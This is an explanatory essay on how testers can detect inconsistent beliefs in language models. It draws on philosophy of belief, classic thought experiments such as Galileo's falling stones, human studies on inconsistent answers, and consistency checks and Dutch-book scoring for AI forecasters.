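# Detecting inconsistent beliefs in language models with constructed scenarios

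## What does it mean for a language model to have inconsistent beliefs?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of writing, and most then train it further on people's ratings of its replies to turn it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Suppose such an assistant calls the sentence "Seven is larger than two" true and, in a fresh conversation, calls "Two is smaller than or equal to seven" false. These answers can't both be right. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use this hypothetical case in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* to ask what such a model would really believe.

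A language model's answers are inconsistent if they cannot all be right, whatever the facts are. Testers can look for inconsistency with a constructed scenario, which is a test case or a linked set of questions that does not let the model keep all of its assumptions at once. Describing clashing answers as inconsistent beliefs assumes that the model has beliefs and that its answers express them.

### Why speak of beliefs at all

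The most permissive answer comes from interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) definition, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when one can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. What goes on inside the system does not matter. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider this view as an alternative to the idea that models only pass on human text, as a printing press does. They stress that, on this view, very simple creatures could have beliefs and consciousness is not required. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein said that beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as tectonic plates exist if the best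 theory of the geological data includes them.

Pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to have beliefs, attributes beliefs to too many things. A thermometer, for example, behaves just as it would if it believed that the room was at 20 degrees and wanted to report it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore distinguishes pure interpretationism from versions that add a condition. Daniel Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Thermometers fail this condition because the expansion of mercury already explains everything they do. Large language models have a better case. Nobody predicts a model's reply about a patient by working through its billions of internal numbers, but "it thinks this patient is at low risk" may predict a good deal. Smolin and Wilder report that, for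 the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief does predict many different responses.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show what a model believes. A person who prefers a dollar if P to a dollar if Q reveals which she thinks is more likely, but a model cannot collect the dollar, and it is unclear that it would care about one. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read every number in it, so Herrmann and Levinstein look there for a pattern of activity that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. To count as belief-like, the pattern should be accurate on questions the model ought to know. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is reworded but keeps its meaning. It should also be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the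 sizes of numbers. Finally, the model should use the pattern. In their toy example, experimenters shift the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the state that marks a sentence as false, and the model begins to recommend a newspaper for the rain.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and models may fall short. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark (2023), who found that the internal direction marking truth could differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. They call this weak evidence against uniformity, and the models studied are now old. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about models' internal representations. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they argue that language models meet key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation.

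The two camps disagree about where to look for belief, but both require a fair amount of consistency to attribute it. Goldstein and Lederman assume a rational system in their definition. Herrmann and Levinstein make coherence a standard for belief, and they cite Donald Davidson's stronger claim that an isolated "belief" that fits with no others is not a belief. On these views, a model that contradicted itself at every turn would have no beliefs. Calling a model's beliefs inconsistent therefore makes sense only if the conflicts are local and the model is otherwise orderly enough for talk of belief to be useful, as is the case with people.

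Sceptics think it is a mistake to describe language models as having beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that using words such as "knows" and "believes" can lead us to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Herrmann and Levinstein quote his argument that a bare model does not really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to achieve with how it achieves it. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product, so a program rewarded for predicting text might do the same. The reply seems right, but it only leaves the possibility open, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representations that track the truth.

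Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that an output has literal meaning only if it is produced with the right kind of intention, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. If so, the two answers about seven and two do not contradict each other, because neither has literal meaning. This would change how we describe a test more than whether we should run it, because a user still reads both answers as English and cannot sensibly rely on both.

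A modest notion of belief is enough for testing. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had that belief, and he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Testers can similarly treat a belief as a state they attribute to a model because it predicts many of the model's answers and choices, without assuming that the model has a human-like mind. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of their results and still refuse to call what they found belief.

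### Statements, probabilities and actions

Contradictory statements are the most obvious kind of inconsistency. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether the cup in a picture is to the right of the dog, and "no" when asked whether the dog is to the left of the cup. A set of answers can also be inconsistent even when any two of them are compatible, as with "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna". A tester who compared only pairs of answers would miss this inconsistency.

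A model's probabilities can conflict even when it asserts nothing outright. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the number is either even or odd. The two probabilities must therefore add up to 1, so a model that gives 0.7 to each is inconsistent. Likewise, two things together can never be more probable than one of them alone. A model that gives 0.8 to "Proust was a French author" cannot coherently give 0.9 to "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Probabilities are coherent if they follow such rules, even if the model has no grounds for them, as it might if it gave 0.9 to an even number of stars and 0.1 to an odd one.

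A model's actions can also be inconsistent with its stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder imagine a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. The bet stakes one point to win two, so at 60% its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. The expected gain is positive whenever the probability is above 1/(2 + 1), or one third, so the model acted as though the probability were lower than that.

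This last conflict is weaker than it looks, because declining a bet is neither true nor false. It contradicts the stated 60% only if the model's only goal is to earn points. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain unusual betting behaviour, and a model trained to avoid gambling might refuse at any odds. A scenario that tests actions has to specify the model's goal before we can infer much about its belief. Smolin and Wilder cite earlier studies that report both incoherent probabilities and mismatched actions in language models, and add that humans show the same failings.

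### Error, ignorance, chance and changes of mind

A model's beliefs can be false but consistent, as when it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and therefore that Canberra is not. Ignorance doesn't make a model inconsistent either. It can answer "I don't know" without contradicting itself, and if it has no idea whether the number of stars is even or odd, it should give each a probability of one half.

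Random variation is harder to rule out as an explanation for conflicting answers. At each step a language model produces a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually draws one of the likelier words at random, so the same question can get different answers. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an early chance difference can change the rest of the reasoning and the answer. Smolin and Wilder measured this effect in two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each case, such as whether a given player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, they sampled five passages of reasoning and then drew several probability estimates from each. Typically about half of the variation in the estimates for a single case came from differences between the passages. Conflicting answers to two related questions may therefore be due to chance alone.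 Researchers can check for this by asking the identical question many times and measuring how often the model's answers disagree. That rate is the noise floor, and conflicts between answers to different questions are weak evidence of inconsistent beliefs unless they are clearly more frequent.

A model can change its answer in response to new evidence without being inconsistent. The standard rule, conditionalisation, says that after learning E, the new probability of a claim A should equal the old probability of A given E, or P₁(A) = P₀(A | E). For example, a model may consistently think kidney disease unlikely, then think it likely after reading a worrying blood test. Testers can largely rule out such changes by asking each question in a fresh conversation, since Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model keeps no memory from one conversation to the next.

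That remedy raises another difficulty, because two conversations may not contain the same believer. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a particular conversation, and Goldstein's comment treats each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On that view, conflicting answers from two conversations are more like a disagreement between two people than one person's confusion. But Smolin and Wilder found that a belief inferred from responses that followed one passage of reasoning usually still helped to predict responses that followed a different passage on the same case, though less well than evidence from the same passage did. This suggests that copies of a model share much of what they believe, at least on the medical, game and forecasting questions in that study. A conflict across conversations is therefore evidence about the model, but weaker evidence than a conflict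 within one conversation.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

An ordinary benchmark scores each answer separately against a known right answer and usually reports the percentage correct. If it includes two questions to which the model gives contradictory answers, it will record at least one error, because the answers cannot both be right. It will not record that the answers contradict each other.

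Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, and the questions consist of 50 statements and their negations. If the ten errors fall in ten different pairs, the model has contradicted itself on 10 of the 50 statements. If they fill five whole pairs, it has five misconceptions but no contradictions. The score is 90% in both cases. Most benchmarks don't include the negations, so a model with a perfect score could still contradict itself on closely related questions outside the test.

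A method for reading beliefs from a model's internal activity has had a similar problem. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes, small programs that use this activity to judge whether the sentence the model is processing is true. The probes did well on their datasets, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that those datasets had "Paris is the capital of France" and never "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The drop does not show that models contradict themselves, because these are the probes' judgements and not the model's own answers. It does show that a high score can be misleading when the test leaves out closely related sentences.

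Benchmarks also need questions whose answers nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein note that their own accuracy standard cannot use sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" or "humans have free will", although people would like to know what models believe about them. Any test that needs an answer key therefore cannot detect conflicting beliefs on such topics.

Comparing a model's answers with each other avoids the need for an answer key, but the tester still observes only answers. When the probes failed, Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that the probes had picked up something other than truth, not that the model held contradictory views about Paris. Questions can fail in the same way. In the case of seven and two, the model might have two conflicting beliefs about the order of the numbers. It might instead have read the second sentence differently from the tester, and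 rejected "smaller than or equal to" as a misleading description of two plainly unequal numbers. Or it might have no settled belief, and tend to say "false" to sentences with a certain shape. All three explanations fit the same two answers, so the tester has to ask further questions that the model would answer differently depending on which explanation is right.

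## How does a constructed case expose a conflict between assumptions?

In a thought experiment, someone imagines a situation and works out what would follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) lists many uses for this, including drawing out a contradiction in a theory. Its standard example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies, in which he has a character accept several assumptions one at a time, then describes a case where they can't all be true. A tester can do the same with a language model.

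### Galileo's two stones

Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. Galileo attacks this view in *Two New Sciences*, a conversation in which Simplicio defends Aristotle and Salviati argues against him. Michael Fowler reprints the exchange in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*.

Salviati first asks whether each falling body has a definite speed, fixed by nature, which changes only if something pushes or resists the body. Simplicio has no doubt that it does. Salviati then suggests that if someone joins a fast-falling body to a slow one, the slow one will hold back the fast one and the fast one will speed up the slow one. Simplicio agrees to this too.

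Suppose that a large stone falls with a speed of eight and a small stone with a speed of four, and that the two are tied together. What Simplicio has just granted implies that the pair must fall more slowly than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so on Aristotle's view it must fall faster than eight. (If speed is strictly proportional to weight, the large stone weighs twice as much as the small one, and the pair should fall at twelve.) Simplicio says he is "all at sea".

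He has run into a conflict between four assumptions:

- Heavier bodies fall faster than lighter ones.
- Each body has its own natural speed.
- A slow body holds back a faster one when the two are joined.
- Two stones tied together make one body, which is heavier than either stone.

Giving up any one of these assumptions removes the contradiction, but the contradiction doesn't show which one to give up. Salviati gives up the first and concludes that bodies of the same material all fall at the same speed. He can then keep the others, because two stones that fall equally fast don't hold each other back. But an Aristotelian could keep the first assumption by replying that two stones joined by a string are still two bodies. Simplicio disputes the third, objecting that the small stone adds weight to the large one and so cannot slow it down. Salviati answers that a falling stone does not press on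 another stone falling at the same speed, just as you can't strike a man with a lance if he runs away as fast as you chase him.

Simplicio had accepted each assumption on its own merits before Salviati introduced the tied stones. If Salviati had begun with the stones, Simplicio could have chosen his other assumptions to suit his answer.

### Kuhn and the child's idea of speed

Galileo's argument uses no new observations, so it is puzzling that anyone could learn about nature from it. In *A Function for Thought Experiments*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn answers that thought experiments can reveal that nature does not fit people's expectations, and can also suggest how to revise those expectations and the theory behind them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

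Kuhn used an example from the psychologist Jean Piaget's work on how children judge speed. In *Physical world of the child*, Piaget reports that very young children call one moving object faster than another if it starts behind and ends up in front. They do this without estimating distances or times. They learn only later to think of speed as distance divided by time.

A race, invented here and modeled on Kuhn's example, shows how such an idea can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a child calls a toy car faster if it reaches the finish first, and also if it looks quicker as it moves. In most races the same car does both. But if a red car gets a long head start, it can cross the line just before a blue car that has been gaining on it the whole way. The child then has reason to call each car faster than the other.

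The child saw the entire race and is not missing any facts about it, but the child's idea of "faster" combines two signs of speed that usually coincide. The idea would never cause a problem if they always coincided, so the race teaches the child that they sometimes don't, as well as something about the word. A tester needs unusual cases like this one because ordinary races, however many, would not reveal which sign the child was relying on, or that there were two.

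### Can the story create the conflict?

Critics of thought experiments worry that a vivid story can produce the intuition it is meant to reveal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls many philosophical thought experiments "intuition pumps" and says philosophers often abuse them, though seldom on purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the complaint, the intuitions too often rest on prejudice and faulty common sense.

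Frank Jackson imagined Mary, who knows every physical fact about colour but grew up in surroundings without any. When she first sees a red tomato, she seems to learn something new: what it is like to see red. If so, the physical facts were not all the facts. In Dennett's version, Mary is shown a bright blue banana instead. She protests at once that someone is tricking her, because she knows that bananas are yellow and her physical knowledge lets her recognise the wrong colour. Now she seems to learn nothing new. Both stories start from the same assumption about what Mary knows, but they lead readers towards opposite conclusions.

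One reply draws on the philosopher John Norton, who holds that every thought experiment is an argument, sometimes in disguise, and that its picturesque details may help people think but do nothing to justify the conclusion. A critic can therefore remove the story, write down the premises and check whether the conclusion still follows. Galileo's argument passes this test, since the four assumptions contradict each other with or without the image of falling stones. Mary's case is weaker, because the premise that she would learn something new is the point in dispute, and most of its appeal comes from the image of the tomato.

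The stories are still useful, because people sometimes know things that an explicit question doesn't bring out. Tania Lombrozo, in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life*, describes a 1999 experiment by Schwartz and Black with two imaginary cups of water, one narrow and one wide, filled to the same height. When asked which cup must tilt further before it pours, only 18.8% of participants correctly chose the narrow one. When they closed their eyes and tilted the cups until the imaginary water would start to pour, every participant tilted the narrow cup further. Lombrozo accepts that a thought experiment can be rewritten as an argument, but denies that the person doing it could have reached the same conclusion by arguing.

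A tester has reason to use a scenario to draw out an answer and then state the conflict without the scenario. If the conflict disappears, the scenario probably created it.

Some beliefs still seem to conflict after that check but turn out to be consistent. Judith Thomson imagined that music lovers kidnap you and connect you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your body for nine months. Many people who accept that every innocent person has a right to life also think that you may disconnect him. They can hold both beliefs without contradiction, because a right to life need not include a right to whatever one needs to stay alive.

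### Do people repair a conflict when they meet one?

Salviati pointed out the conflict in Simplicio's beliefs. Igor Bascandziev (2020), in *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, tested whether ordinary people would notice such a conflict on their own. He recruited 600 Americans online and kept the 575 who passed his control questions.

The participants first worked through four scenarios about objects released from moving vehicles. In one, a train travels at a constant 100 miles per hour and a claw drops a ball from the middle of the ceiling. With no wind or air resistance, the ball lands in the middle of the floor, because it keeps the train's forward speed. Many people say that it lands behind the middle, as if it began to lose its forward motion on release. This resembles a medieval theory that a moving object carries an inner force, called impetus,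 that gradually runs out.

Participants then considered four scenarios about the forces on a body riding on something that moves at a constant speed. In one, they were reminded that the Earth's surface moves at about 1,000 miles per hour at the equator and asked whether a person standing there would feel a backward push. Finally, they answered the first four questions again.

Participants did much better on the questions about forces, averaging 3.29 correct out of 4 compared with 2.32 on the first set, and they were more confident in those answers. Many of them therefore gave medieval answers about dropped objects but modern answers about forces. Did they go back and correct the medieval ones?

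One group received no help, and its score rose only slightly, from 2.37 to 2.43. Before the middle set, a second group read a note asking them to consider how their new answers bore on their earlier ones. Their score rose from 2.35 to 2.75. After the middle set, a third group read the explicit conclusion that someone who fell from a cliff would lose no speed relative to the ground beneath, and then indicated whether they agreed. Their score rose from 2.23 to 2.61.

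Bascandziev concludes that exposing a conflict is not enough, and that people must also work out what their answers imply and compare the results. The first claim is well supported, but it's less clear how much of the improvement came from people noticing a contradiction. Bascandziev argues that people who did not understand the connection could have changed their answers in either direction. But the note told people that the new problems would improve their understanding, which hints at which answers to trust, and the explicit conclusion nearly states the answers to the final questions.

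It is also debatable whether the two sets of answers contradict each other. To get from "I feel no backward push" to "the ball lands in the middle", a person must also assume that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving. Someone who believes in impetus rejects that connecting assumption. About a quarter of the third group did not accept the connecting statement when they read it. Those people were wrong about physics, but not necessarily inconsistent. A cleaner test would also include a question about the connecting assumption.

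### Do whales have hair?

Sommer and Lombrozo built such a test in *Do Whales Have Hair?*. They argue that earlier research had never directly shown people holding inconsistent beliefs at the same moment. For example, when people give two different guesses about what share of the world's airports is in the United States, they may not believe either one. Psychologists had also reported that people who thought Princess Diana was murdered were more likely to think that she faked her death. Later work found that nearly all of that correlation came from people who rejected both theories.

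Sommer and Lombrozo set three criteria for a real inconsistency. A single person must give the conflicting answers with no chance to learn anything new in between. The answers must plausibly express beliefs, not guesses. And the person must acknowledge the inconsistency, because otherwise they may have misread a question.

For their first study they wrote four sets of three linked questions, which they call triplets. One triplet asks:

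1. Do whales have hair?
2. Are whales mammals?
3. Do all mammals have hair?

Somebody who answers "no", "yes" and "yes" has contradicted themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo gave each of 500 participants one triplet in one of two orders. In the opaque order, shown above, people answer the question about whales' hair before anything has reminded them that whales are mammals. The transparent order is the reverse, so people reach that question just after saying that all mammals have hair and that whales are mammals. Participants could answer "I don't know" to any question, and the researchers never counted a set that included that answer as inconsistent.

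In the opaque order, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the transparent order. The questions were identical, so the gap comes from their order. Sommer and Lombrozo propose that people make beliefs consistent only when they have them in mind together, because checking all of their beliefs against each other would take far too much computation. Consistent answers were not always correct, and only 27% of people in the opaque order and 39% in the transparent order gave answers that were both.

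The participants then saw all three of their answers together and could change any of them. People with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want a change. Of everyone who wanted one, 69.9% picked an answer that was responsible for an inconsistency. This suggests that people care about being consistent once they can see that their answers conflict.

But a person might want to change an answer because they now understand the question differently. The second study, with 274 participants, tested this explanation with triplets designed to mislead. In one, participants had to say whether all ducks lay eggs, whether male ducks lay eggs, and whether male ducks are ducks. A person can easily answer "yes", "no" and "yes", because "all ducks" at first seems to mean all kinds of duck, and only the second question makes them think about males. Taken literally, the answers contradict each other,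 but the person never believed that male ducks lay eggs.

Each participant answered one general-knowledge triplet, such as the one about whales, and one ambiguous triplet, such as the one about ducks, both in the opaque order. They then reviewed their answers and chose a reason for changing or keeping them. They could say the problem was their answer or their interpretation of the question, or write in another reason.

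| Type of triplet | Participants with inconsistent answers | Of these, blamed their answer | Of these, blamed their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 21.9% | 42% | 56% |
| Ambiguous | 37.7% | 8% | 87% |

Sommer and Lombrozo designed the ambiguous triplets to involve no conflict of belief, yet these produced more contradictions than the general-knowledge triplets. A tester who only counted contradictions would wrongly conclude that the ambiguous triplets exposed more conflict. Only the participants' reasons distinguished the two types. People chose to revise at similar rates for both, and when those with inconsistent answers revised, they nearly always moved towards consistency (97% of the time for general knowledge and 92% for ambiguous wording).

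Even for general knowledge, most people with inconsistent answers blamed their interpretation. Some may have been protecting their pride, but some whales have hair only around the time of birth, so "no" is a fair answer to the whale question if it is about adults. Sommer and Lombrozo report that 8% of the participants in the second study, or about 22 people, gave inconsistent answers, wanted to revise them and said that their own answer had been wrong. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate. A simple count of contradictions would give 21.9%.

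### Turning the whale questions into a test for a model

The following adaptation is an illustration and not an experiment that Sommer and Lombrozo ran.

1. **Name the assumptions.** Write the conflict out as a short argument: all mammals have hair, whales are mammals, so whales have hair. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, and only one of these is inconsistent, the one that accepts both assumptions and denies the conclusion.

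2. **Ask about each assumption in a separate session.** Start a fresh conversation for "Do all mammals have hair?" and another for "Are whales mammals?", and allow "I don't know". Repeat each question, say 20 times. If the model does not steadily accept both assumptions, this triplet can't expose a conflict between them and its view of whales.

3. **Ask the question where they meet.** In another fresh conversation, ask "Do whales have hair?", again 20 times. For comparison, ask all three questions within one conversation in the transparent order.

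4. **Show the answers together.** Present the three questions with the model's most common answers. Ask whether all the answers can be right, which one it would change if not, and whether that answer was wrong or the question was unclear. Do the same with consistent sets, so that being asked does not itself signal a mistake.

5. **Run the ducks as well.** Put an ambiguous triplet through the same steps. If the model treats the ducks and the whales alike, its explanations don't help to separate conflicting beliefs from shifts of meaning.

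The repetitions in steps 2 and 3 matter because a single set of answers is easy to misread. A model that answered every question by tossing a coin would produce an inconsistent set one time in eight. Suppose a model answers "yes" 20 times out of 20 when asked whether whales are mammals, "yes" 19 times when asked whether all mammals have hair, and "no" 17 times when asked whether whales have hair. If the tester draws one answer at random from each batch, the chance of an inconsistent set is 1 × 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, so the conflict is stable. If the model answers "no" to the last question only 10 times, the chance is still about 48%, but the model has no settled answer to that question and may be guessing.

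Much of the human study's design also works for language models. The logic of the triplet does not depend on who answers it, and opaque and transparent orders can be compared just as well. Asking each question in a fresh conversation prevents learning between answers more strictly than was possible with people. Repeating each question also protects better against guesses than the human study did, where each person answered once and the main protection was an "I don't know" option.

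The opaque order is harder to reproduce. Sommer and Lombrozo relied on people not having the relevant facts in mind. A model that reasons in writing may write "whales are mammals, and mammals have hair" before answering, which recreates the transparent order even in a fresh conversation. The whale question is also familiar trivia. A serious test would need less familiar facts, because a model may have learned the right answer to this one from its training text without connecting it to other facts.

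Some of the evidence people draw on has no clear equivalent in a model. Bascandziev chose his questions about forces because people remember how it feels to ride in a vehicle, and a model trained on text has no such memories.

The biggest loss when testing a model instead of a person is the requirement that the person acknowledge the inconsistency. People who blamed their interpretation of the duck question could remember, seconds later, how they had first understood it. A model in a new conversation has no memory of producing the three answers, so it can only explain why they clash by reading them as it would read anyone's. It may also concede an inconsistency because the tester seems to expect a correction. Better evidence comes from further questions that separate the possible meanings, such as "Does an adult whale have any hair?" and "Does every whale have hair at some stage of its life?"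 A model that answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second probably took the original question to be about adult whales, in which case it has not contradicted itself. Other changes of wording need separate checks.

A correction is also less likely to last in a model than in a person. Someone who realises that whales must have hair may remember it the next day, but a model that corrects itself in one conversation will usually start the next with the same weights as before, and may well give the wrong answer about whales again.

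## How can inconsistency be measured when the right answer is unknown?

When a tester can't check any single answer, they can still ask a model several questions whose answers are linked and see whether its answers are consistent with each other. For example, nobody can look up next year's election results, but a tester can check whether a model's forecasts of them contradict one another.

Suppose that before the 2026 football World Cup a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. It should also have given Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team can't win the tournament otherwise. If it said 40%, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, and the tester knew this before the tournament began. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to introduce a general method. They were mainly worried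 about models that become better than people at some task, since no human could then mark the answers.

### At least one answer is wrong

A consistency rule links a relation between questions to a relation between their correct answers. Write R for the first relation and S for the second. If the questions x₁, …, xₙ stand in relation R, then their correct answers must stand in relation S, even if nobody knows what those answers are. A model f is consistent with the rule if its own answers always do the same:

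R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the Argentina case, R holds because the first event cannot happen without the second, and S requires the second event's probability to be at least as high as the first's. People must be able to verify both relations, but they don't need to know how good Argentina is.

A single violation of a consistency check proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but it does not show which. Passing proves much less, because a model can pass every check a tester thought of and still fail another.

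Software engineers already had a version of this idea, called metamorphic testing. They run a program on several related inputs and check that a logical relation holds between the outputs. Fluri and colleagues describe their method as metamorphic testing applied to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, not just hard to find.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues tried the method in three settings. The first was chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in about a fifth of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%.

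Another chess rule is that a position's rating should barely change after the player makes the program's recommended move, because the rating is supposed to reflect the best play from both sides. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black a 0% chance. An amateur can see that the two estimates can't both be right, but it takes some knowledge of chess to see that the move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

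For the second setting, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023, for forecasts. They used four rules:

- The probabilities of an event and of its negation must add up to 1.
- Rewording a question must not change the answer.
- Some quantities can move in only one direction. For example, the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower over time.
- The probabilities must obey Bayes' rule, P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), since both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

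GPT-4 broke the negation rule by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases, and its score for breaking Bayes' rule exceeded 0.2 in 58.8%. Fluri and colleagues suggest that more complicated checks may keep finding errors even as models improve. That may be true, but these percentages exaggerate the difference between the two checks. Their score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation, so a gap of only 0.04 scores 0.2.

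They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words to estimate how much its answers vary by chance. The answers differed by more than 0.2 for 6% of questions. With four different wordings, they differed that much for about 31%. Chance therefore explains less than a fifth of the large disagreements between wordings.

In the third setting, models made legal judgements. In one experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo read descriptions of 1,560 suspects and decided whether to grant each one bail. The researchers created ten variants of each suspect, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. For 78 suspects (5%), the decision moved in the wrong direction on at least one variant. Most of these shifts were to or from "undecided", and the model went from refusing bail to granting it after the record got worse in only three cases.

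The bail rule assumes that, in fairness, a worse record should never help a suspect. Fluri and colleagues considered asking whether the suspect would reoffend, as earlier studies did. They chose the bail question because an extra crime could conceivably lower someone's true chance of reoffending, in which case an apparent violation would not be an error.

Even the simple rules need this kind of scrutiny. In one of their sets of paraphrases, one question is about an armed conflict between the United States and China that causes "at least 100 deaths", and another is about a conflict that causes "no less than 100 casualties". Casualties usually include the wounded, so a model would be right to give the second question a higher probability.

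### Ten checks on one scale

Fluri and colleagues had devised a separate score for each rule, such as the one with a square root for Bayes' rule, so nobody could say whether a 0.2 on one rule was as bad as a 0.2 on another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) set out to measure every violation in the same unit. The table below lists their ten checks. We added an extra column for a forecaster that answers 50% to everything.

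| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy | Does "always 50%" pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same | Yes |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | Yes |
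| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No |
| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes |

The researchers collected questions from two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, and generated others from news articles. GPT-4o wrote the linked questions, and another language model call rejected sets whose questions were not logically linked as intended. The forecaster under test then answered each question separately.

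Paleka and colleagues score the answers by treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices. A claim with a probability of 0.7 costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. If the prices are inconsistent, a trader can make a profit whatever happens, which economists call arbitrage. With fixed prices, the trader could repeat the same trades forever and make an infinite profit, so the scoring uses an imaginary market whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. Moving the price of a claim from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

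Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. The trader moves both prices to 0.555. If the claim is true, the trader loses 0.232 on the first version and gains 0.328 on the second. If it is false, the trader gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The net profit is about 0.095 either way, and no other choice of prices guarantees more.

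Small disagreements are inevitable, so Paleka and colleagues count a violation only if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. This is roughly the profit when a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, which sum to 1.1 instead of 1. An error of the same size gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If a forecaster gives 0.89 to an event and 0.01 to its negation, the sum is also off by 0.1, but the profit is about 0.057.

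Their second score compares the forecaster with an imaginary one that runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. It counts a violation when the mismatch is larger than the sampling error from 400 runs would plausibly produce. They chose 400 to make the two scores agree on simple cases, not to match any model's actual variability. Both scores therefore allow for some noise, but neither measures how much the tested model's answers vary when a question is repeated. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, exceeded the 0.01 threshold on 58% of the negation pairs from the forecasting sites, and without repeated questions it is hard to tell how much of that was chance.

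### De Finetti's theorem

Checks like these each test one rule, and a forecaster can pass several of them even though its probabilities conflict. For example, a model might give each of three candidates a 40% chance of winning an election that exactly one of them will win. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, because they leave 20% for the third candidate, but all three add up to 120% when they should add up to 100%.

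A result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti covers all such cases. It concerns Dutch books, which are sets of bets at a forecaster's own stated odds that lose the forecaster money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone who believes a claim to degree 0.51, and its negation also to degree 0.51, would pay 51 cents for a bet on each that returns $1 if it wins. The two bets together cost $1.02 and are certain to return exactly $1.

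*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states the theorem that forecasts for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book. Forecasts are coherent when some single assignment of probabilities to the possible outcomes would produce all of them.

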